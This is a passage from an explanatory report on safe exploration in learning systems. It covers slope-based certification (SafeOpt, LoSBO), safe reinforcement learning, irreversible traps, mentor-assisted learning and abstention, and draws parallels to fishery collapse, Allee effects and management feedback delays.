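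The certificate for action 5 depends on the assumed slope of 0.2. If the true slope can be 0.4, the harm at 5 could be as high as 0.4 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.6, and the learner should have certified actions only up to 3.5. The measurement at action 2 is the same in both cases, so it cannot reveal the error before the learner tries action 5. A smaller step, to 3.5, could have revealed it. With a slope of 0.4, the harm there would be about 0.9, which is still safe but higher than a slope of 0.2 could produce, even with the largest errors at both points. SafeOpt does not require this check, because its proof takes the slope as given.

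Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, extended the method to several constraints, so that an action counts as safe only if it satisfies all of them. They proved that repeated expansion eventually covers all the actions that a learner can certify step by step from the starting set, up to a small tolerance. The learner cannot cross a wide gap between safe actions, so if actions between 9 and 12 are harmful and those above 12 are harmless, a learner that starts at 2 will never find the ones above 12.

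### Why practical versions can lose the guarantee

Most versions of SafeOpt take their bounds from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result of each untried action and attaches a standard deviation to the prediction. The standard deviation is small near past trials and large far from them. The upper bound on harm is

prediction + β × standard deviation

The multiplier β must be large enough for the bound to hold for every action and after every trial at once. In the proven formulas, β is the sum of the unknown function's norm, a measure of its complexity, and a term that depends on the measurement noise, the required confidence and the data collected so far.

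As far as Fiedler and colleagues knew, every implementation had replaced these formulas with a rule of thumb. A later summary, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025), reports that β is usually set to a constant 2. The theoretical guarantee then no longer applies. In one of the valid formulas, the second term alone is already about 3 before any data arrive, assuming 99% confidence and a correctly specified noise level. A smaller β may work in a particular case, but experiments by Fiedler and colleagues showed significant failures of the bounds even in fairly benign settings.

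The formulas in the original proofs can be so cautious that the learner never explores, so Fiedler and colleagues put a newer, tighter bound into the algorithm, which they called Real-β-SafeOpt. It keeps the guarantee, and its bounds are often not much wider than those from the rule of thumb. But someone still has to supply an upper limit on the norm, and the researchers know of no way to derive one from ordinary engineering knowledge. When they supplied a wrong value in simulation, significant safety violations followed.

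Their main remedy, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), certifies actions using only a maximum slope and a maximum measurement error, as in the worked example, so it needs no norm. The Gaussian process only helps choose which certified action to try next, so a badly chosen β can waste trials but cannot make them unsafe. In tests, LoSBO also outperformed existing methods on several classes of artificial functions.

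This is a considerable improvement, because an engineer can check a slope against physical knowledge or a detailed simulation, which is hardly possible with a norm. The slope may still be wrong, as it was when a possible harm of 1.6 was certified as safe, and the error bound may be wrong too. Estimates of the northern cod were too high for years. A persistent error like this is especially dangerous for the Gaussian process, which treats errors as independent and centred on zero. If a hundred readings are all 0.2 too low, it will produce a narrow interval around the wrong value.

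### From single actions to sequences

SafeOpt can jump to any certified action, but a rover on Mars has to drive to its next location and may be unable to get back. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann) therefore adds two conditions to the slope test. A new location joins the safe set only if the rover can reach it from the existing set and return by a safe route. These conditions keep the rover from getting stuck as long as the estimates are right.

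Their algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements. Computing time for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, while the weighted average takes the same time to update however much data the rover has collected. The average's error bound includes a term for differences between neighbouring locations. This term equals the assumed slope times the averaging distance, and more measurements cannot remove it. Murali and colleagues acknowledge that the method expands its safe set more cautiously and needs more steps.

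They tested it on a 40-by-40 map of real Martian terrain, counting inclines above 29 degrees as unsafe. Exploration took 0.79 seconds of computing and caused no violations, compared with 10.73 seconds and one violation for an earlier method based on Gaussian processes. It was clearly faster, but a difference of one violation could easily be chance. They also report 1,979 certified safe locations against 674, which cannot be right as stated because the map has only 1,600 cells. They reused the slope they had assumed for artificial grids with random safety values, so the result does not show that a mission planner could have chosen a valid slope for that terrain in advance.

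CoLSafe-MDP has a correct model of how the rover moves, but Yang and colleagues' program starts with only a set of possible next states for each state and action. It finds the largest feasible zone that is safe under all these possibilities, collects data throughout the zone, rules out possibilities that the data contradict, and recalculates the zone. Yang and colleagues prove that without a continuity assumption, such as a maximum slope, the zone cannot grow beyond what the starting model allows.

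The assumed maximum slope strongly affected their results. In a simple simulated task whose true maximum slope was 1.73, the program found all of the true feasible zone when it assumed 1.73 or 1.90, but only 1.08% when it assumed 2.00 and 0.84% when it assumed 2.50. The sudden drop probably comes from the task's whole-number grid. When the program extrapolates from one grid point to the next, a slope of 2.00 allows outcomes exactly two units away, which a slope of 1.90 rules out. In a system with continuous states, the share found might fall more gradually as the assumed slope increases.

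What the program knew at the start mattered just as much. It found the whole zone when Yang and colleagues gave it the exact behaviour of the system within two units of the starting point, but only 0.44% of the zone when the radius was one unit. With the default settings, it found about 52% of the zone for a pendulum and 96% for a steered unicycle. It committed no violations in any task. In the first task, however, the initial set of possible next states always contained the true one, because Yang and colleagues had centred it there. The absence of violations confirms that the method works when its central assumption holds, but doesn't show how often the assumption would hold on a real machine.

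### Falling back on a cautious policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues) starts with a complete policy that is safe but mediocre, perhaps from a simulator or old records. Its algorithm, SOOPER, lets a new policy control the machine while keeping a running total of the cost. Before each action, SOOPER adds to this total a pessimistic forecast of the cost of taking that action and following the old policy afterwards. If the sum is below the budget, the new policy acts. Otherwise, the old policy chooses the action.

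Suppose the budget is 10, the car has already incurred a cost of 4, and future costs are not discounted. An action with a forecast cost of 5 is acceptable because it brings the total to 9. An action with a forecast cost of 7 would bring the total to 11, so the car uses the old policy instead. The condition for caution, like the trigger point in a harvest rule, is set before anyone has a reason to dispute it.

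Between episodes, SOOPER improves the new policy inside a learned model of the machine, where it can make mistakes safely. A simulated episode ends whenever the old policy would have to intervene, and the new policy then receives only a pessimistic estimate of the reward the old one would have collected. Training therefore favours behaviour that collects more reward without using up the budget. Training also rewards visits to states where the model is uncertain, since data from those states can enlarge the set of policies that pass the test.

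Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. They also bound the regret, the total a learner loses compared with the best policy it could have followed, and show that the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. Many earlier methods enlarged the safe set before pursuing the reward, so they could perform arbitrarily badly in the first phase. In *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints*, Losalka and Scarlett (2024) identify the same problem in methods like SafeOpt, where enlarging the safe set can itself lead to high regret.

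The proof assumes that the starting policy is safe under every model the prior knowledge allows, and that the designer knows the maximum slopes and a bound on the norm of the unknown dynamics. The last assumption is similar to one that Fiedler and colleagues consider impossible to check with current engineering knowledge. The practical version estimates uncertainty from the disagreement among several neural networks, so the guarantee applies to this version only if that disagreement reliably measures error.

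In simulation, Wendl and colleagues trained starting policies under slightly wrong physics and then let SOOPER continue under the correct physics. It stayed within the budget on all five tasks and ended up performing at least as well as any competing method that also stayed within it. They then trained it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. It ended with roughly twice the reward of the starting policy and stayed within the budget throughout. Those results are averages over five training runs. Even if none of the five runs broke the budget, the true rate of such failures could be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

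### Testing a policy in many possible models

SBSRL, an algorithm by Vignola and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the one behind SOOPER, handles uncertainty by drawing many possible models of the machine from prior knowledge and trimming them as data arrive. It accepts a policy for the next episode only if the policy's expected cost is within a slightly reduced budget in every model. The sampled models act like the operating models in management strategy evaluation, but the learner repeats the test before each episode. A policy that fails badly in one model cannot pass by doing well in the others, which avoids the averaging that Rochet and Rice criticised in fisheries simulations.

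The proof requires at least one sampled model to be very close to the real machine. If each draw has a probability p of being close enough, the number of draws M needed to include such a model with probability 1 − δ is

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p)

For a δ of 5%, M is 299 if p is 1%, and about 3 million if p is one in a million. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical number can be large, but report that far fewer samples produced safe policies in their experiments. The proof does not cover the smaller number, so a designer who uses it is relying on those experiments.

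Reducing the budget leaves a buffer for the remaining difference between the closest model and the machine. For a given difference, the buffer grows with the square of the episode length, so doubling the episode requires four times the buffer or much closer models. If the buffer were large enough, no policy would meet the reduced budget.

SBSRL stayed within its limit in two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a moving cart, with five runs of each. A version that applied the constraint only to the average model violated it in both tasks. On a real race car, where the limit was on kinetic energy lost in collisions, SBSRL stayed within it in three runs, and the average-model version lost more energy. The two versions are otherwise largely the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of allowing for uncertainty. It does not test what happens when all the models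 are wrong in the same way. The version on the car used an ensemble of neural networks that had learned from the same records, so they could share an error, much as successive stock assessments do.

### Learning without resets

SOOPER and SBSRL both learn in episodes, and someone has to return the car to its starting position after each one. Many machines in use cannot be reset this way, and neither can a fishery. Prajapat and colleagues designed SageDynX for a learner that has only one continuous run and must satisfy its constraints at every step.

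SageDynX always keeps a plan that leads back to a region where the machine can remain safely, and the plan must work under every model consistent with the data so far. Whenever the machine has collected useful data, it can make a new plan instead of going back, as long as the new plan also includes a way back. SageDynX chooses plans that might pass through states where the model's predictions are uncertain, so that the machine can collect data there. If the machine misses those states, the attempt is still informative, because the deviation shows that the model was inaccurate somewhere along the route.

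Small errors can compound over a long plan. Suppose that the model may be wrong by 0.01 at each step and that the system can magnify any existing error by 10% per step. After 20 steps, the predicted position could be wrong by as much as 0.57. The learner must keep at least that distance from any obstacle, so it can follow only cautious plans until the model improves.

Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the method stays safe at every step and gets close to the best performance over its planning horizon in finite time. They assume a bound on the norm of the dynamics and a strict maximum on the noise. The safe region must exist from the start, the machine must be able to move freely within it, and the designer must already know its dynamics to within a small tolerance. Like SafeOpt, the method cannot discover safe policies if reaching them from its starting point would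 require trying unsafe ones.

The tests simulated a racing car and a drone tracing a heart shape, with ten runs of each. SageDynX had about a tenth of the regret of two alternatives, one that never updated its model and one that explored for the first 500 or 1,000 steps before pursuing the task. Calculating a control sequence for the car took about 32 milliseconds on a laptop processor, fast enough for real-time use. These results support learning only what the task requires, but they come from simulations, where the researchers could make the assumptions true.

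### Where the assumptions come from

Yang and colleagues suggest two ways to build the starting model their method needs. For a robot with well-understood mechanics, an engineer can specify ranges for its mass, friction and other parameters. For a less well-understood system, a designer can fit a statistical model to old data and widen the model's uncertainty until it covers the observations. The first approach will miss any mechanism the engineer left out, and the second may fail under conditions the old data did not include.

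A learner can also estimate the maximum slope from data. Yang and colleagues describe a method that repeatedly draws pairs of observations, records the steepest slope in each batch, and estimates the maximum from the distribution of those values. But all the pairs come from actions that have already been tried. If harm rises by 0.1 per unit up to action 5 and by 0.4 beyond it, the slope estimated from safe data below 5 will be about 0.1. With an upper bound of 0.7 on harm at action 5, a learner using that slope would certify every action up to 8 as safe, though the true harm at 8 would be 1.8.

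When the true slope is uncertain, Yang and colleagues advise designers to start with an overestimate and lower it gradually until they find a reasonable solution, without going below the true value. Lowering the estimate is easy because designers can see the feasible zone grow and the performance improve. They have no comparable signal that the estimate has fallen below the true slope, and the first evidence may be a violation.

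## What can a learner do when one mistake may be irreversible?

A learner must survive a violation to use the evidence from it. Some violations lead to a trap, a state from which the learner cannot recover, and most mathematical theories of learning do not account for traps.

The usual goal is for the average regret per step to shrink towards zero. A learner achieves this by trying every action often enough to find out which works best. Suppose it has ten possible actions, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and tries each one 100 times before settling on the best. It loses at most 1,000 units of reward during the trials, which is 0.1% of the most it could earn over a million steps. It can make up for its early errors because each one loses at most 1 unit and doesn't affect later steps.

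Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which the learner cannot make up for an error. In one world, action *a* gives a reward of 1 every time, while action *b* moves the learner permanently to a state with no reward. In another world, the two actions are swapped. The learner cannot tell which world it is in without acting, and whichever action it tries first could be the irreversible mistake. Over a million steps, a wrong first choice loses about a million units of reward.

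Researchers usually make assumptions that avoid the problem. Some assume that someone periodically returns the learner to its starting point, and others that it can get from any state to any other. A third group compares the learner only with the best it could still do from its present state, so a learner that has ruined its prospects can still count as performing perfectly. Kosoy notes that algorithms built to learn in sufficiently general environments under such standards eventually enter every trap they encounter.

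### Small risks and clean records

If each exploratory act has an independent 1% chance of ending in a trap, the learner has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting through 100 acts without being trapped. A learner that acts many times therefore needs a much lower risk per act.

Such a low risk is hard to confirm. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, remind surgeons of a simple rule for complications they have never seen. If none has occurred in n patients, and n is above 30, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is about 3/n. The rule comes from finding the risk p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

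(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Showing that a risk is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. Even then, if the true risk were 1 in 10,000, another 30,000 trials would have a 95% chance of including at least one failure.

That is the pessimistic end of the range. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such upper bounds to be conservative can backfire when people base decisions on them, and recommends using all the available information instead. If every level of risk had seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance of getting through another 30,000 trials without a failure, after 30,000 clean ones, would be about 50%. Good physical reasons to expect a low risk would raise that chance.

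The rule also requires the trials to resemble later actions. A robot's 30,000 safe trips at one speed provide very little evidence about its safety at a higher speed, unless its designer can justify an assumption that connects the two. This matters for a learner that keeps enlarging its safe set, because its next action is often one it has never tried.

### Exploring enough to be optimal everywhere

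In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that even a fairly modest goal, asymptotic optimality, is dangerous. A learner is asymptotically optimal if, with probability 1, its expected future reward approaches the best still attainable from its current position. This must hold in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. A trapped learner meets this definition because no policy could do better from inside the trap.

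The theorem assumes that the true environment offers no way to approach the maximum reward forever, which Cohen and colleagues call the "No Heaven" assumption. Under this assumption, for any event, an asymptotically optimal learner will with probability 1 either see it happen or lose access to it. If the event is the learner's destruction, the learner is eventually destroyed or reaches a point after which no recognisable situation gives it even a small fixed chance of destroying itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced machine in the real world would normally be able to destroy itself.

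The proof shows that such a learner must keep trying everything. Suppose it tries some course of action nine times and then gives it up for good. There is a possible environment that matches everything it has seen, but in which a tenth try would bring the maximum reward forever. A learner that must become optimal in that environment too cannot stop at nine tries, or at any other number. If one of these courses of action has at least a probability ε of destroying the learner each time, the chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. A second theorem gives a slightly weaker result for learners that have to approach the optimum only on average over time.

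The theorem gives no date for the destruction, which could be extremely far in the future if ε is tiny. "Incapacitated" also covers some harmless cases, such as a machine that people have successfully protected from itself. The main lesson is that designers should not demand optimality in every computable environment. The methods that rely on a maximum slope do not require it, because they rule out in advance any environment where the tenth identical try suddenly has a completely different result from the first nine.

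Cohen and colleagues accept that a sensible learner may stop exploring. In one of their examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, while a risky one gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The learner starts out 50% sure that the date will never come and 25% sure that it has already passed. It values each step 10% less than the one before. One early test raises the expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If a test at step 100 also fails, the learner becomes 99% sure that the risky action will never give a reward. Another test would then lower the expected value to at most 0.46, so the learner stops testing, even though it might be wrong about the risky action.

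### Learning from a helper

Kosoy's solution is to let the learner hand some decisions to an advisor. When it does, the advisor acts, and the learner observes both the action and its result. The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the advisor behaves in it. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current belief in each one, and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a fixed period.
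2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action here under every hypothesis still in play. If so, it acts. If not, it delegates.
3. It updates its beliefs and permanently drops any hypothesis that has become too improbable.

The check works because Kosoy assumes that the advisor never enters a trap, so anything the advisor might do is safe. The advisor must also have at least a small probability of choosing the best long-term action in every state. The advisor can otherwise be mediocre, and the learner can end up performing far better than the advisor does.

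Kosoy proved a bound on total regret that grows with the three-quarter power of the planning horizon, and a bound on the number of delegations that grows with its fourth root. Making the horizon 16 times as long therefore multiplies the regret bound by about 8 but only doubles the delegation bound. Both bounds get much worse as the list of hypotheses grows, and they hold only when the numbers of states and actions are finite.

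In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) dropped the finite list. In their model, each decision has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is the overall chance of avoiding it. The learner never sees the probabilities and can only ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation. Regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the learner's.

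The paper's first theorem shows that if the learner asks the mentor in a vanishing share of rounds, its worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning that it almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and knowing which one reveals nothing about the other sections.

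Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million decisions, and the wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. A learner that asks 1,000 times can know the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the rest and makes about 450,000 wrong decisions. Its chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000.

The positive theorem needs two further assumptions. The first is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. The formal condition limits how many arbitrary patterns the class can fit, and for some classes the situations must also vary somewhat randomly. The second assumption, called local generalization, is that copying what the mentor did in a similar situation adds a risk of at most L times the distance between the two situations, for some constant L.

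The algorithm keeps a weight on each candidate policy. To keep mistakes rare, it queries the mentor at random times and uses the responses to update the weights. To limit the harm from each mistake, it also queries the mentor whenever the present situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor demonstrated the action the algorithm is about to take. Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that the total regret and the share of rounds with a query both approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

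### How much help the learner needs

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extended the result in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) to learners whose actions change their future states and who must earn reward as well as avoid disaster. The learner and the mentor start in the same state, and each follows its own path. If the mentor reaches a good state and the learner falls into a trap, the learner's regret grows with every later step. They proved that the average regret per step still approaches zero, as does the share of steps on which the learner asks for help. As far as they know, this is the first such guarantee for irreversible environments with infinitely many states.

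The learner needs no new algorithm for this. Because it never sees the payoffs, its safety guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. In the proof, "catastrophe" can therefore mean a departure from the states the mentor would have reached, and a learner that avoids such departures gets nearly the same payoff as the mentor.

Both results depend heavily on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The table shows the share of a million rounds in which the learner asks for help, calculated from only the main term of each bound with the constants set to 1.

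| Dimensions | 2024 bound | 2025 bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 2 | 25% | 10% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |
| 100 | 97% | 93% |

With ten dimensions, the 2025 bound falls to 10% only after 10²² rounds. These are upper bounds, so a learner may need less help in an easy environment, but a guarantee that it will eventually become self-sufficient is of little use for a machine that has to describe its surroundings in detail. Plaut and Liévano-Karim's team say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It also needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody has. The team suggests starting with recorded demonstrations so the learner does not have to ask about every region of the space.

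The guarantees also depend on how good the mentor is. Plaut, Zhu and Russell measure the learner against the mentor, so low regret is worthless if the mentor causes a catastrophe. They suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that lack a mentor who is almost always safe. Cohen and colleagues designed a learner called Mentee that asks for help when it expects to gain a lot of information. They proved that it eventually performs at least as well as its mentor, but they too rely on the mentor not to cause a disaster.

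They prefer a mentor who chooses the action to one who only vetoes the learner's choices. Some dangerous sequences of actions are so complicated that a mentor would never think of them, but might not recognise the danger if the learner proposed one.

These helpers don't have to know where the limit is, as long as they stay on the safe side of it themselves. A fisher whose habits have kept a stock healthy for generations might qualify, at least until the stock's productivity changes. The scientists who advised on northern cod would not have qualified, because they shared the managers' mistaken belief about the stock's size.

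In a more practical system, the helper rescues the learner instead of advising it. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes PAINT, a program that learns to recognise states it cannot leave by itself and asks for help when it is in one. It needed thousands of labels marking whether states were reversible, though this was far fewer labels than earlier safe-learning methods needed. Rescue can work when a robot has dropped an object out of reach, but not when it has destroyed itself.

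### Abstaining when nobody can help

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, consider a learner with no mentor. In each round it sees a situation and either abstains, for a reward of zero, or follows a policy that works well in familiar conditions. The reward for acting is at most 1, but the loss can be any size. The reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between situations, so the possible loss grows as situations become less familiar.

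They proved that a learner that always acts in the first round, no matter how unfamiliar the situation is, can have infinite expected regret. They also proved that if every situation is far from familiar ones, no algorithm can guarantee that average regret approaches zero. The learner cannot find out whether acting is worthwhile without risking a ruinous loss, and if it never acts, it may give up a reward in every round.

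The algorithm therefore draws a boundary around the familiar region and always abstains outside it. It divides the inside into small cells and acts in each one until the results show that acting there does harm. The boundary's radius is the natural logarithm of the number of rounds, or about 14 for a million rounds. If L is 1, no single action inside the boundary causes a loss much greater than 14, which the learner can make up. If situations come from a fixed distribution, the average regret approaches zero, though slowly when there are many dimensions or many unfamiliar situations.

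This caution is much weaker than SafeOpt's, which requires evidence that an action is safe before the learner takes it. The learner would still fall into a real trap inside the boundary. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is unconditionally irreparable. A long enough run can make up for any finite loss, so an error is catastrophic only when the run is too short to recover from it.

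### How long depleted stocks take to recover

The same is true of most fishery collapses. In the Schaefer model, if fishing stops, the productive stock from the earlier example takes about three years to grow from 250 tonnes to its target of 500, and about six years from 100 tonnes.

In *Resilience and Recovery of Overexploited Marine Populations*, Neubauer, Jensen and colleagues (2013) studied recovery times for 153 stocks of fish and invertebrates that had fallen below half the biomass that gives the maximum sustainable yield. Some had done so more than once, for a total of 184 depletions. The researchers modelled how long each stock took to return to the full maximum-yield biomass, using a method that can include stocks that had not yet recovered.

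They found that an average stock could generally recover within ten years if managers quickly cut fishing below the rate for maximum sustainable yield and the stock did not collapse, meaning fall below a fifth of the target biomass. With no fishing, the median recovery time was 5 years, and the middle half of the predictions ran from 3 to 10 years. With fishing at the maximum-yield rate, the median rose only to 8 years, but the middle half of the predictions ran from 5 to 27 years.

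The Schaefer model helps explain the wide range. In the model, a depleted stock fished at that rate approaches its target more and more slowly and never quite reaches it. A real stock needs a run of good recruitment to get there, and nobody can predict when that will come. A deeper cut in fishing lets the stock recover without such a run.

Collapsed stocks took longer to recover, and their recovery times were harder to predict. For some collapsed cod stocks, the median predicted recovery time was about ten years, with wide uncertainty. Atlantic halibut off New England had been at roughly 1% of its target biomass for about a century before rebuilding began, and its predicted recovery could take decades. Slow-growing species also recovered late.

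Surprisingly, stocks with a long history of moderate overfishing recovered faster. Neubauer and colleagues suggest that fish adapt to fishing by maturing earlier, which makes the population grow faster. But a stock that withstands 50 years of overfishing before it becomes depleted may have been hardier from the start, so the result is weak evidence that overfishing benefits a stock.

The evidence for prompt cuts is stronger because it agrees with the basic arithmetic of population growth, but it still comes from comparing stocks that managers treated differently for their own reasons. The recovery dates also come from stock assessments, which have sometimes shown recoveries that later data contradicted. When Neubauer and colleagues wrote, 62 of their stocks were still depleted, and fleets were fishing only 23% of those stocks at less than the maximum-yield rate. In Dalhousie University's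 *Don't call it a comeback* (2013), co-author Jeffrey Hutchings said that politicians put off cuts because they fear short-term job losses.

### Stocks that fail to regrow at low density

The standard models assume that each fish contributes most to population growth when it has few competitors. The opposite can also happen, which biologists call an Allee effect or depensation. *Ten principles from evolutionary ecology essential for effective marine conservation* lists several causes. Abalone and sea urchins that live too far apart fertilise fewer eggs, and fish that depend on a school for defence are easier prey when the school is small. *Increased natural mortality at low abundance can generate an Allee effect* (Kuparinen and Hutchings, 2014) found that higher adult mortality in depleted cod stocks could produce the effect, and that natural mortality had risen dramatically in some of these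 stocks, possibly because of seals.

An Allee effect can prevent a stock from recovering even if it doesn't make growth negative. If fishing has reduced the same productive stock to 50 tonnes, it grows by 19 tonnes a year in the ordinary Schaefer model, but by only 3.8 tonnes in the modified version that Schijns and colleagues used for northern cod. If boats fishing for other species accidentally catch 4 tonnes a year, the stock recovers in the ordinary model but slowly shrinks in the modified one.

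Perälä, Hutchings and Kuparinen (2022), in *Allee effects and the Allee-effect zone in northwest Atlantic cod*, looked for an Allee effect in a cod stock south of Newfoundland. They fitted four models of recruitment to data from 1959 to 2017. The two models that allowed for an Allee effect fitted much better than the other two from the mid-1970s onwards, and both gave a probability of almost 100% that the effect was real. They estimated that it begins when spawning biomass falls below 86,000 to 90,000 tonnes, about 45% of the highest level on record.

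The threshold is less certain than the Allee effect itself. When the researchers halved the upper bounds on the models' parameters, the estimated threshold fell to between 62,000 and 65,000 tonnes. Canada's official limit estimate for the stock, 66,000 tonnes, is well below the original estimates and just above the new ones. In all four models, the researchers also assumed that the link between spawners and recruits stayed the same for almost 60 years. If the sea became less favourable to young cod during that time, recruitment would have fallen first and spawning biomass later, which could look much like an Allee effect.

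The team also repeated the analysis year by year, using only the data available at the time. In 1959 and 1965, while the stock was still large, the evidence for an Allee effect was neutral to weak. It became strong only by 1977, after the stock had fallen to low levels. Managers relying only on this stock's data could not have identified the danger zone until the stock was already in it.

But they can learn from stocks that others have already depleted. An earlier analysis that Perälä and colleagues cite found Allee effects in four of nine herring populations. Nine populations are too few to show how common the effect is, but the finding is enough for a manager of a healthy stock to doubt the usual assumption that a small population will grow back quickly.

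## What does delayed feedback do to a system learning its limit?

Feedback delay is the time between an action and the observation that shows its effect. A fishery manager with an accurate estimate of the limit and a sound harvest rule can still take a stock past the limit if the rule uses stock data that are several years old.

### Four delays in a fishery

Catching too many spawners reduces the number of eggs immediately, but nobody can notice the missing fish until they would have been large enough to catch. Mackerel start to spawn at about two years old, so a recruitment failure takes at least that long to reduce the spawning biomass. Lucky years of strong recruitment can hide the harm for longer, as they did for northern cod until 1984. Pélissié and colleagues found that when a collapse follows an abrupt drop in productivity, it usually comes 4 to 12 years later.

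The data also take time to gather. Fleets' total catch for one year becomes available the next year, and some surveys run only every second year. The estimate then takes years to settle. Revising the 1986 figure for northern cod, for example, took three years.

Finally, the effect of a decision takes years to appear in the data. Kell, Pilling and colleagues (2005) trace an example in *An evaluation of the implicit management procedure used for some ICES roundfish*. Scientists receive the 2001 catch data in 2002 and use them to recommend a quota for 2003. That quota affects the spawning stock at the start of 2004, and the first data that could show the effect arrive in 2005. Kell and colleagues call this a five-year lag, counting both the first and last years, and add that a firm conclusion takes even longer because the newest estimates are the least certain.

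A government can shorten some of this by paying for faster surveys or by meeting more often. It cannot make a fish mature sooner.

### What delay does when the knowledge is perfect

Kell and colleagues also measured how much harm the lag does. They simulated eight stocks of cod, haddock, hake, saithe and whiting for 30 years, with 100 runs for each case. In one case, the fleet fished at exactly ICES's precautionary rate every year, as ICES's own projections assumed. In another, the simulated scientists knew the size of the stock perfectly but had to forecast it to set a quota in tonnes for a later year. In the last, they had to do the same but estimate the size of the stock from imperfect data.

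For North Sea cod, the simple projection showed the stock recovering above Blim and very probably staying there. With perfect knowledge and a realistic lag, the stock was below Blim in some runs, and when the data were also imperfect, it collapsed in many. Kell and colleagues conclude that better assessments will not necessarily produce better management, since stocks crashed at supposedly safe fishing levels even when the scientists knew their exact size.

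The first two cases are good evidence about delay because they have the same fish and target and differ only in how the target becomes a catch. The size of the effect is less certain. The simulated fleet took its whole quota unless that required a fishing mortality above 2.5, a level that removes about 92% of the fish, and a real fleet might give up earlier. On the other hand, the simulated fleet never exceeded its quota or misreported its catch.

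### How a correction becomes an overshoot

A small model shows why late information is dangerous even when it is accurate. Take the productive stock from the earlier examples, with a target of 500 tonnes. Near the target its surplus is about 100 tonnes a year (96 tonnes at a biomass of 400 or 600). Suppose that the manager allows a catch of 100 tonnes, minus a fraction k of the stock's shortfall from the target, and that the biomass figure is d years old. If x is the shortfall, then

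x(t+1) = x(t) − k × x(t−d)

The number k is how strongly the manager corrects. If k is 0.5, a reported shortfall of 100 tonnes cuts the catch by 50.

Levin and May (1976), in *A note on difference-delay equations*, analysed equations of this kind. As Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0*, states the result, the shortfall dies away if and only if k is above zero and below

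2 cos(dπ / (2d + 1))

The shortfall can swing from one side of the target to the other as it dies away. To avoid that, it must be able to shrink by a constant factor λ each year. Putting this into the equation gives k = λᵈ(1 − λ), and the right-hand side is at most dᵈ/(d + 1)ᵈ⁺¹. If k is larger than this, the correction must overshoot. For a delay of one year, for example, the limit is 1/4, the maximum of λ(1 − λ).

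| Delay (years) | Can settle without overshoot if k is at most | Settles eventually if k is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.45 |

The first year of delay does the most damage. It cuts the strongest correction that avoids overshoot to a quarter of what it was.

Suppose the stock has been at 400 tonnes for some years and the manager begins to correct. The table shows the stock's biomass, in tonnes, under four arrangements.

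| Year | k = 0.5, no delay | k = 0.14, two-year delay | k = 0.5, two-year delay | k = 0.7, two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 2 | 475 | 428 | 500 | 540 |
| 4 | 494 | 454 | 575 | 631 |
| 6 | 498 | 472 | 550 | 526 |
| 8 | 500 | 484 | 475 | 362 |
| 10 | 500 | 491 | 444 | 390 |

With the strongest correction, the manager is always responding to a stock that has since changed. In year 6 the biomass is down to 526 tonnes and falling fast, but the latest figure is the 631 tonnes of year 4, so the fleet may take 192 tonnes, almost twice the surplus. The stock reaches its lowest point in year 9, at 344 tonnes, which is less than it started with. By year 11 it has recovered to 486 tonnes, but the manager closes the fishery that year because the figure from year 9 has just arrived.

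### Too strong or too weak

With gentle correction, at k = 0.14, the stock in the table climbs steadily to its target and never passes it, but gentle correction has a drawback when the stock itself changes. Suppose the stock is at 500 tonnes when r falls from 0.4 to 0.2, halving its production from 100 tonnes a year to 50. The manager does not know this, and with a two-year delay the first cut in the catch comes in year 3 whatever the value of k.

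If k is 0.5, the stock drops to about 310 tonnes in year 5, swings for a while and settles near 396. If k is 0.14, the cuts never stop the decline. In year 7 the stock falls below 200 tonnes, the estimated limit in the earlier examples, and by year 12 it is gone.

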